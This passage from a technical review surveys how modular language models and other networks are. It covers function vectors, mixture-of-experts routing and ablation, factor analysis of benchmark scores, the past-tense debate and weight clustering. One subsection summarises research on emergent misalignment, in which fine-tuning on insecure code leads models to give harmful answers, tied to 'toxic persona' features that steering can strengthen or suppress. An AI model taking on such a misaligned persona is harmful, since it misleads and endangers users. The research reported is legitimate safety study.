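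One prompt can be enough to produce such a vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracted vectors from individual prompts and injected them into uninformative prompts to test whether this restored the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. Function vectors did not work on the Gemma 3 models in that paper's experiments, so the method doesn't apply equally well to all models.

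These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent the current task as a direction and act on it, but much weaker evidence about how the later layers respond. A vector for opposites and a vector for translation might activate separate groups of neurons, or they might change how a shared group behaves. The usual procedure averages each head's effect over many tasks before choosing the best heads, so the heads are often the same for different tasks. In that case, the tasks share the machinery for signalling the task, whatever the later layers do.

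What people define as one task may also correspond to several signals inside the model. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, including opposites and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four models with 7 to 72 billion weights, a relation's function vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice questions. On an ambiguous prompt that ended with "salty", adding the vector for opposites from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the vector from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words, and adding the one from multiple-choice questions mostly favoured an opening bracket.

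Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, regardless of format. The top five heads by this measure did not overlap with the top five by causal effect in any model. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when the source prompts were English, French and multiple-choice, though their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors when the formats matched. The models seem to represent opposites across formats, but mostly in heads other than those with the largest influence on the answer.

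The list of heads that carry a task signal also depends on the selection method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text. On one task, this method and the causal method agreed on only 2 of 10 heads, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40. Heads that respond to a task also don't always help perform it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that, in three small Pythia models, some of these heads work against the correct answer.

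### The explicit router in a mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, where a dense model has one. A router in each layer chooses a few of them for every token. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W to get one logit per expert, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to one:

z = Wx

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

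Only the k experts with the largest shares run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

Suppose there are four experts, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each by the sum gives shares of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run on this token, and the layer outputs 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen shares to add up to one, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

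The router makes this choice separately for every token in every layer. A layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts has more than a trillion possible combinations, and a long answer on one subject can easily use most of the experts. Many models also have one or two shared experts that process every token.

Left to itself, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others then learn very little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing term to the training loss:

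L = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one choice per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to a single expert with probability 1 gives 4.

Load balancing can hinder the formation of modules. If training balances each document separately, the router has to spread the tokens from a page of mathematics over all the experts, so it can't reserve any of them for mathematics. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, measured this with Wikipedia text in eight languages that mostly use different scripts. Their model ran 4 of 32 experts per token, so each language could have had four experts to itself. When they balanced over single sequences, they could make the experts more specialised only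 by using them less evenly. Balancing over many sequences made the experts both more specialised and more evenly used. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less than the number of sequences balanced over.

Falke and colleagues also tried assigning experts by hand, sending every token to its own language's experts, but this gave worse predictions than letting the router learn. They got the best results by assigning only the tokens that a classifier could confidently match to a language, about half of them, and leaving the rest to the router. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so a complete division by language would separate tokens that the model benefits from treating alike. These experiments used text whose domains were unusually easy to tell apart.

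### What the experts specialise in

Early evidence did not show that experts specialise in subjects such as biology or law, despite their name. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on an early open model of this kind, compared which experts the router chose for different collections of text at the first, middle and last layers. The distributions were very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of mathematics problems. The choice of experts was more clearly related to the form of the text. For example, indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, and neighbouring tokens often shared an expert.

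The router's design explains part of this. Because it multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix, the logits of two tokens can't differ by much if their vectors are close:

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves a tighter version of this bound and checks it in five models. The converse doesn't hold, since tokens with very different vectors can still go to the same experts. An expert therefore handles certain regions of activation space, and those regions needn't match any topic a person would name. In the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code. In later layers, the experts differed more between the two as the vector came to reflect the context.

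Their results also show that routing patterns can be misleading. In deep layers, unrelated prompts sometimes used almost identical experts while the model was reading them. The experts that went unused at that stage still mattered once the model began to write its answer, so a study that recorded routing only on prompts would have missed them.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts have intelligible jobs, but much narrower ones than handling a whole subject. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages on which it added most to the residual stream and had a language model describe its role in a sentence. They then tested how well the description could be used to distinguish new passages on which the expert was active from passages that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One expert in the model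 OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical names, and another handles patent language. An expert in a Qwen model responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 OLMoE experts at random and wrote 20 new sentences for each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should activate at "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time. The test did not remove any experts, so it is evidence about what they add to the output but not about what the model would lose without them.

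In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion, partly from the same model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, described each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with a single domain would all fall into one cluster, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the experts were more coherent than chance but closer to random collections than to single-topic specialists.

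Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why an expert might take on unrelated jobs. One is that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference, as happens with features that share neurons. The other is load balancing over small batches, which spreads text on one subject across many experts. The cluster count depends on how finely one divides topics. With 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine could fill several, so 11 clusters are stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against broad ones. The two groups also chose their evidence differently. An expert's 20 strongest passages may well share a theme even if the router also sends it many other things, so a description based on those passages needn't cover everything the expert does.

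Looking inside the experts helps to reconcile these findings. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in six models by how much it added to the residual stream on a given kind of text:

I = ‖w‖ · √(Σₜ (pₜaₜ)²)

In this formula, aₜ is the neuron's activation on token t, pₜ is the share the router gives the neuron's expert, and w is the vector of the neuron's output weights. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each kind of text, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

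Some of this overlap could arise simply because the same experts run on the same kind of text. The researchers therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The measured overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the pattern extends to particular neurons within experts.

Experts still specialize to some degree. For a given domain, Zhou and colleagues found that 13–23% of experts held more than their expected share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. These experts contained 66–83% of such neurons, and the router sent them more text from that domain than from others. But they also contained neurons for other domains, which explains how a study of routing can find either a weak link between topics and experts or almost none. Even in a model with separate experts and a router, the experts need not be the functional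 modules, because the neurons for one domain are spread across several experts that also contain neurons for other domains.

Those sets of neurons may not be modules. They are defined by subject, but they also change with the format of the text. Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same content shared only about 35% of their neurons, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Zhou and colleagues report from ablation tests that the models rely on a domain's top neurons, but that alone doesn't show that the models don't need those neurons for other domains.

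### What happens when experts are missing

Experiments that remove experts show that routing patterns are a poor guide to which experts matter. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics that developers use to choose which experts to delete, including how often the router chooses an expert and how strongly it responds. Using 200 tokens per layer in three models, they compared the damage from removing the active expert that ranked highest on each statistic with the damage from removing the one that ranked lowest. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage in any of the 60 combinations tested.

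One reason is redundancy. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of the eight active experts in a single layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, a very small change. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats.) In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. An expert may therefore have a function even if removing it does no harm, like an attention head with a backup.

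In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) report the most direct test of whether groups of experts are modules. They studied Command A+, an open Cohere model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active at a time, plus one shared expert. For each of six kinds of text, they listed the 16 experts most associated with it, and they fixed their predictions before removing any experts. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt the model's performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts would, and hurt performance on any related kind at most a third as much. This criterion is close to the definition of a module given at the start, but it replaces "little effect" with a number.

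| Experts removed | Rise in loss on own text | Upper range for random experts | Largest rise on other text | Module on the raw figures? | Module allowing for sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, barely | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
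| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, barely | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Only the Arabic group passed the strict test. Removing this group made the model about six times as uncertain about the next token of Arabic text. The result held when Salomone and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of the model with more precise weights. They suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because of its distinctive script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code draw on shared reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has a distinctive script, yet the Chinese group failed the test.

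Whether the other groups looked like modules depended on the measurement. In the table, which measures how well the model predicts given text, removing the mathematics experts barely affected general text. When the model had to solve problems, removing them lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and by 11 on general questions. Those tests used only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that these experts contribute to reasoning that both kinds of problem need. Removing the code experts made the model worse at predicting code but did not detectably change its success at programming, again on a small test. Someone who used only one measure could have reported three modules or one, depending on the measure. The same procedure recovered a known separation between language and task experts in the routing of a Qwen model, which makes it less likely that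 the method is unable to detect structure.

Smaller pieces of knowledge can also depend on particular experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), switching off one expert in one layer reduced the probability that the model would continue "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" with "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) searched for the experts behind individual facts by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Removing the experts it identified left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language. The model could still answer the rest in at least one language.

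### Training experts to be modules

Standard training seems to be a major reason experts don't form modules. Nandakumar and colleagues proved that a one-layer model can give every task in their template world its own expert. But when they trained models on such data, the match between tasks and experts was much clearer if the training objective explicitly rewarded it.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found a way to encourage modules without labelling any tasks. They relied on the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject. For each document, the router first averages its shares over all the tokens and picks the d experts with the highest averages:

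D = top d of (1/T) Σₜ gₜ

T is the number of tokens in the document, and gₜ lists the router's shares for token t. During training, the router must choose the experts for every token in the document from the pool D. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model doesn't depend on one size. Load balancing applies across many documents, so a single document can use only a few experts while the whole collection uses all of them.

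They compared this model with a standard one that had the same architecture and training data. Each had 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion were active for any token. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject in a set of exam questions, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy and the new one about 1. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 15 and 3 points. Tokens that used similar experts in the standard model were grammatically similar (prepositions, for example), while in the new model they came from texts on similar subjects, such as health or US politics. With all their experts, the two models performed about equally well overall, though the new one was slightly worse on some tests, including school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

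Keeping only a quarter of the experts tests whether they are sufficient for a subject, but not whether other subjects need them. Groups chosen for different subjects may share many experts. The experimenters also trained a group of 32 experts further, separately from the rest, and put them back among the original 128. The full model improved, though less than the 32 experts had by themselves. For those experts to count as a module, the extra training would also have to leave the model's other abilities largely unchanged.

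## Behaviour: scores, transfer, interference and error patterns

As with networks S and T, correct answers alone can't show whether two tasks share a mechanism. Psychologists could rarely look inside the brain, so they asked whether people who do well on one task also do well on another, whether practice on one helps with the other, whether the two are hard to do at once, and what mistakes people make. Researchers now look for similar signs in language models, but each sign has explanations other than a shared mechanism.

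### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, helps people with every mental test. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is

scoreᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where the loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that test. If all scores are on a standard scale, tests i and j have a correlation of λᵢλⱼ. Factor analysis works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings.

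Godfrey Thomson later showed that the same correlations can appear without a general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, independent parts that vary in strength from person to person, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their parts, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis finds a single factor that accounts for half the variation in scores. Yet with ten tests, only about one part in a thousand contributes to all of them.

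A single factor could account for most of the variation in language models' test scores even if each model were a collection of separate networks, one per test. Training a bigger model on more text usually improves most of its abilities together. Suppose these differences in size and training text account for three quarters of the variation in every score, and the rest is specific to each test. Any two tests then correlate at 0.75, and one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across all the tests.

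*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models, and took this as strong evidence of a general capability. Model size is a rival explanation with some direct support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models, in which the largest factor, "comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. Differences in training could also matter. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests, and asked whether it reflects general intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

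Controlling for one ability doesn't rule out other causes of a shared factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation. Statistically removing the effect of fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) lowered the figure only to 76.8%. This is good evidence that the creativity factor isn't just fluid reasoning. But models may also differ in size, data or fine-tuning in ways that help with all creative tasks and that the reasoning score doesn't capture.

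Comparing only models of the same size, trained on the same text, would remove much of this problem, though Thomson's explanation would still be possible. Low correlations would not be strong evidence against a shared mechanism either. If the tasks share a mechanism that works equally well in every model, it creates no differences between models and so no correlation.

### Transfer and doing two things at once

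Transfer occurs when training on one task improves another. The weights responsible might only help the model read the question or put its answer in the right format. Transfer can also come from a shared starting point. Wortsman and colleagues kept a separate mask for each task, but a new mask could start from the average of earlier ones.

In dual-task experiments, people do two things at once, such as remembering a list of digits while reading. If performance suffers, the tasks probably both need the same thing, but that could be the eyes, the voice or attention. Network S, for example, uses separate parts for its tasks but can't do both at once, because it has only one pair of number inputs and one cue.

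A lack of interference between two tasks is also hard to interpret, because the tasks may still share a mechanism. A person might switch a shared mechanism between tasks quickly enough to hide the competition for it. A transformer doesn't need to switch, because it applies the same MLP weights at every position in the text. One mechanism can work on two problems at two positions at once.

### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated behaviour

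Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later work on the models' internals points to something more like a shared cue, although the effect alone might suggest that writing code and giving advice share a mechanism.

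*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such fine-tuning. It found features, or directions in the models' activity, that correspond to misaligned characters. One, a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined. They could increase misalignment by moving the activity towards this direction and reduce it by moving the activity away, a technique called steering.

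*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

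In network S, a fault in the cue would likewise disturb both tasks, although they use different neurons. The persona features may work similarly, changing which kind of character the model imitates but not what it knows about code and medicine. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment. This fits the explanation, because repairing many separately damaged abilities would probably take more data.

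Steering shows that changing a feature is enough to change the behaviour, but fine-tuning could also change it in other ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning also makes the model worse at keeping different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep the characters distinct. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift towards bad characters would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour.

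### The past-tense debate

Since the 1980s, psychologists and linguists have used the English past tense to argue about whether one network doing two things shows that one mechanism does both. Regular verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "walk/walked", while fewer than 200 irregular verbs form it in other ways, as in "go/went" and "keep/kept". Children often say "came" at first, then "comed" for a while, then "came" again. Children and adults also readily give invented verbs a regular past tense, such as "wugged" for "wug", so they can't be relying on memory alone.

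Steven Pinker and his colleagues proposed that people use two mechanisms to form the past tense. A speaker first searches memory for an irregular form and, if none is found, adds "-ed" by rule. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a network that produced both regular and irregular past tenses without an explicit rule or a list of exceptions. It split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so "help" became "_he", "hel", "elp" and "lp_", and then broke these groups into features of the sounds. Each output unit added up its weighted inputs and tended to switch on if the total exceeded a threshold. When a unit was wrongly off, training raised the weights from its active inputs by a small fixed amount, and when it was wrongly on, training lowered them.

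After training on many verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland's network had strong connections from inputs for a final "p" or "k" to outputs for an added "t" sound, as in "helped". The same connections helped produce "kept", while connections from the "ee" and final "p" of "keep" changed the vowel. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule might be only a description of what such a network does.

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that Rumelhart and McClelland's network had failed at its task. By their estimate, its strongest response was correct for only about 67% of verbs. It also produced forms such as "ated", and its child-like period of "comed" errors depended on the order of training, in which a large number of regular verbs followed the irregular ones. Their deeper objection was that Rumelhart and McClelland had judged the model by comparing its overall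 output with children's. That comparison can't show whether a network replaces rules or is the hardware that carries them out, as a computer's circuits carry out a program.

Better networks removed many of the failures but left this question open. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that reads a word's sounds in order, then produces the past tense one sound at a time. Their data contained 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. The network learned 99.9% of the regular and 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training set. It got 98.9% of new regular verbs right but only 28.6% of new irregular ones, though its mistakes on the irregular verbs were forms like "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" might also say. A rule-learning program did perfectly on new regular verbs but failed on every irregular one, including those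 it had trained on.

Kirov and Cotterell said they could not tell whether their network contained one path or two. When they trained a version on several verb forms at once, its accuracy on new past tenses stayed at 95.1%. The tasks shared a network without any overall transfer, which is another reason not to treat a lack of transfer as evidence of separate parts.

It can be unclear whether there are one or two mechanisms even when the whole formula is known. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed learners that had to do both jobs. Each input x was a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels followed one rule, while the rest were random and so had to be memorised. One learner, equivalent to an extremely wide network with a random first layer, computes

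f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(x·xᵢ/d),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and k turns the similarity between two inputs into a number. When d is large, two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so their similarity is close to 0, while an input's similarity to itself is about 1. If k(0) = 0, the formula is therefore approximately

f(x) ≈ a(u·x)/d + b·wₘ,

with u = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, a = k′(0) and b = k(1) − k′(0). The last term appears only if x is training example m. The term with u applies to every input, like a rule, and the last term adds a stored correction for one example, like a memory. But both depend on the same weights w, so supporters of one mechanism and supporters of two could each claim this learner. Farné and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large weights could improve the rule while making recall of the exceptions worse. Behaviour can thus show a trade-off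 between rule and memory without the learner having a separate set of weights for each.

### The connectionist reply

Connectionists such as McClelland argued that a theory of the past tense should use what regular and irregular verbs have in common. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson found that 177 of 181 irregular English verbs partly follow the regular pattern. "Kept" and "told", for example, end in "t" or "d" like regular past tenses, and "sang" keeps the consonants of "sing". A single network can produce these forms partly with the connections it uses for regular verbs. A theory in which irregular forms come only from memory doesn't explain why so many of them look partly regular.

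They also tested the idea that children suddenly acquire a rule and then apply it to any verb, whatever its sound or meaning. The records of three children fitted gradual learning over about a year. Supporters of the rule had cited Adam, a child whose use of regular past tenses rose from 0 to 100% within three months, but the 100% figure came from only eight observations. Meaning also affected the choice of past tense. In one experiment, people usually gave the invented verb "frink" the past tense "frank" when the context suggested drinking, but were more likely to say "frinked" when it suggested blinking.

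These results are evidence against a rule that ignores meaning, but they don't require a single mechanism. Memory and a rule could compete, with meaning affecting which one determines the output. McClelland and Patterson accepted that a rule-based model with gradual learning and probabilistic outcomes "could become empirically indistinguishable from a connectionist account". Evidence from patients doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are either. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced opposite deficits by impairing one past-tense network in two ways.

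Invented words are a harder test than overall accuracy, because a network can't have memorised them. *Are we there yet?* (2019) found that networks, like people, gave more irregular forms to invented verbs that resembled many real irregular ones, but the networks' responses to individual verbs matched people's poorly. Networks and people also differ on Spanish verbs that have an irregular stem in forms such as "pongo" ("I put") and "ponga" but not in "pones". *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that transformers extend this pattern too readily, while people underlearn it. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) also found that transformers didn't generalise as people do. These mismatches are good reasons to doubt that the networks work as people do, but they don't show how many mechanisms either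 has.

### One task, several pathways

A model can also use more than one mechanism for a single task. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer, at around 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It was probably imitating how people explain addition, so a model's own account is weak evidence about the mechanism.

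Small networks trained on clock arithmetic also combine partial answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* examined networks that add on a clock with 59 hours. One group of neurons had a frequency of 15, so its output peaked every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 hours. Such a group favours answers roughly four hours apart, and groups with other spacings rule out most of the wrong ones. The paper found this in both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza networks.

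The Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in an intermediate step. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the midpoint in Pizza is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This vector contains only half the angle w(a + b), so the MLP has to double it. In Clock, the MLP multiplies its inputs to get the whole angle. Zhong and colleagues reported that networks switched abruptly between the algorithms as they varied the networks' width and attention strength.

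Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on hundreds of networks by recording which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In both designs, these pairs clustered where a and b were equal or close, as Pizza predicts. They concluded that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They did find a different intermediate step in a third design, which passed a and b to the neurons separately. Its first layer kept four numbers for each frequency,

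(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb),

whereas the others had already added the two points together and kept only two. They still regard all the designs as versions of one algorithm, because adding the points discards some of the information but leaves the later steps much the same.

### When behaviour rules out a mechanism

Behaviour can rule out a mechanism if no model using that mechanism could produce it. Pinker and Prince gave an example from Oykangand, an Australian language in which "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same set of three-sound groups: "#al", "alg", "lga", "gal" and "al#", where # marks the edge of a word. A network that receives only this set must treat the words identically, whatever its weights. Speakers distinguish them, so they can't be using that representation alone. This rules out one way of representing words, but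 not networks in general. Kirov and Cotterell's network avoids the problem by reading the sounds in order.

This works only if the class of models is narrow. Prince and Pinker (1988) complained that connectionists could either defend simple networks, which make testable predictions, or extend the idea to networks that can compute anything. Networks of the second kind explain nothing without reference to the rules they carry out.

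In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to a common theory, naming a picture takes two stages: choosing a word by its meaning, then assembling its sounds. LLaVA, a model that takes in pictures and text, chooses words but has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make meaning-based errors on the same pictures as patients, but not sound-based errors.

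Researchers damaged a model by multiplying some of its weights by random factors, and repeated this with 50 sets of random numbers. Then they compared its answers on 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. For each type of response, they checked whether the pictures that often produced it in patients also did so in the model.

| Response | Predicted to match? | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
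| Correct | Yes | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Related meaning ("dog" for "cat") | Yes | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Related meaning and sound | Yes | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Unrelated word | Yes | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Non-word that sounds similar | No firm prediction | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| No response | No firm prediction | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Similar-sounding word ("mat" for "cat") | No | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
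| Unrelated non-word | No | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

The results fit the predictions, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The ranges for "dog" and "mat" errors overlap, and the correlation for "mat" errors reached 0.27 when the damage was in layer 19. The prediction wasn't entirely blind, because the group's earlier work had already found that the model produced too few errors of this kind. The evidence for a split between error types also comes from only one model. For the four smaller models they tested, Yang and colleagues reported only that correct answers matched patients' to some extent, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27.

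The positive correlations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some pictures are harder to name than others. Both patients and the model had trouble with "stethoscope", for example. Yang and colleagues use overall difficulty to explain the match for similar-sounding non-words, which they think arise in different ways in patients and in LLaVA. The missing match for "mat" errors is more informative, since it suggests that patients use information about sound that LLaVA lacks. But that information needn't belong to a separate stage. A single network that learned the meanings and sounds of words together might also produce "mat" for "cat", and on the same pictures as patients. The comparison is evidence against models without access to sound, but comparing patients with this kind of single network would better test whether people need two stages.

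## Wiring: looking for clusters in the connections

Behaviour rarely shows how many mechanisms a network has, so some researchers look at the connections instead. Unlike a brain, an artificial network comes with a complete record of its wiring. If a module does most of its computation internally, its neurons should have strong connections to one another and weak ones to the rest of the network. Researchers can search for such groups and then check whether they do different jobs.

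### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges that join some of them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a neural network as a graph in which each neuron is a node. Edges join neurons in neighbouring layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is one filter's whole output.

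In the graph, a strong negative connection, which lets one neuron switch another off, counts the same as a strong positive one. The graph also leaves out the offsets that set each neuron's threshold.

Filan and colleagues scored a division of the graph into k groups by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of the edges leaving group i) / (total edge weight at the neurons of group i)

A low n-cut means that little of each group's connection weight leads outside it. Suppose the graph is two triangles joined by one edge, and every edge has weight 1. In each triangle, two corners have two edges and the third has three, for a total of 7 edge ends. One of these belongs to the edge that leaves the triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives 1/7, which is the probability that an edge leads out of its triangle if we pick a triangle at random and then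 one of its edge ends at random.

The other common score is the modularity Q, the index that Béna and Goodman used for their two groups of neurons. For edges of equal weight it is

Q = Σᵢ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²],

where m is the number of edges in the graph, eᵢ is the number inside group i, and dᵢ is the number of edge ends in that group. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if the edges were placed at random and every node kept its number of edges. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and 7 of the 14 edge ends, so

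Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

Putting all six nodes in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method gives each neuron a set of coordinates that place strongly connected neurons close together, then groups nearby points. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, where A is the matrix of edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the total edge weight at each neuron. One coordinate is enough to separate the two triangles. Its values are about 1, 1 and 0.59 in one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.59 in the other, so the split can be made at zero.

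### How clustered trained networks are

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and divided each network's neurons into 12 groups. For comparison, they made 50 copies of each network and shuffled the weights within every layer. The copies have the same weights as the original, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut, the arrangement of the weights must be responsible, not just the presence of a few large ones.

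They also tested the effects of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruning, which here removed 90% of the weights.

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
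| Penalty on absolute weights, and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

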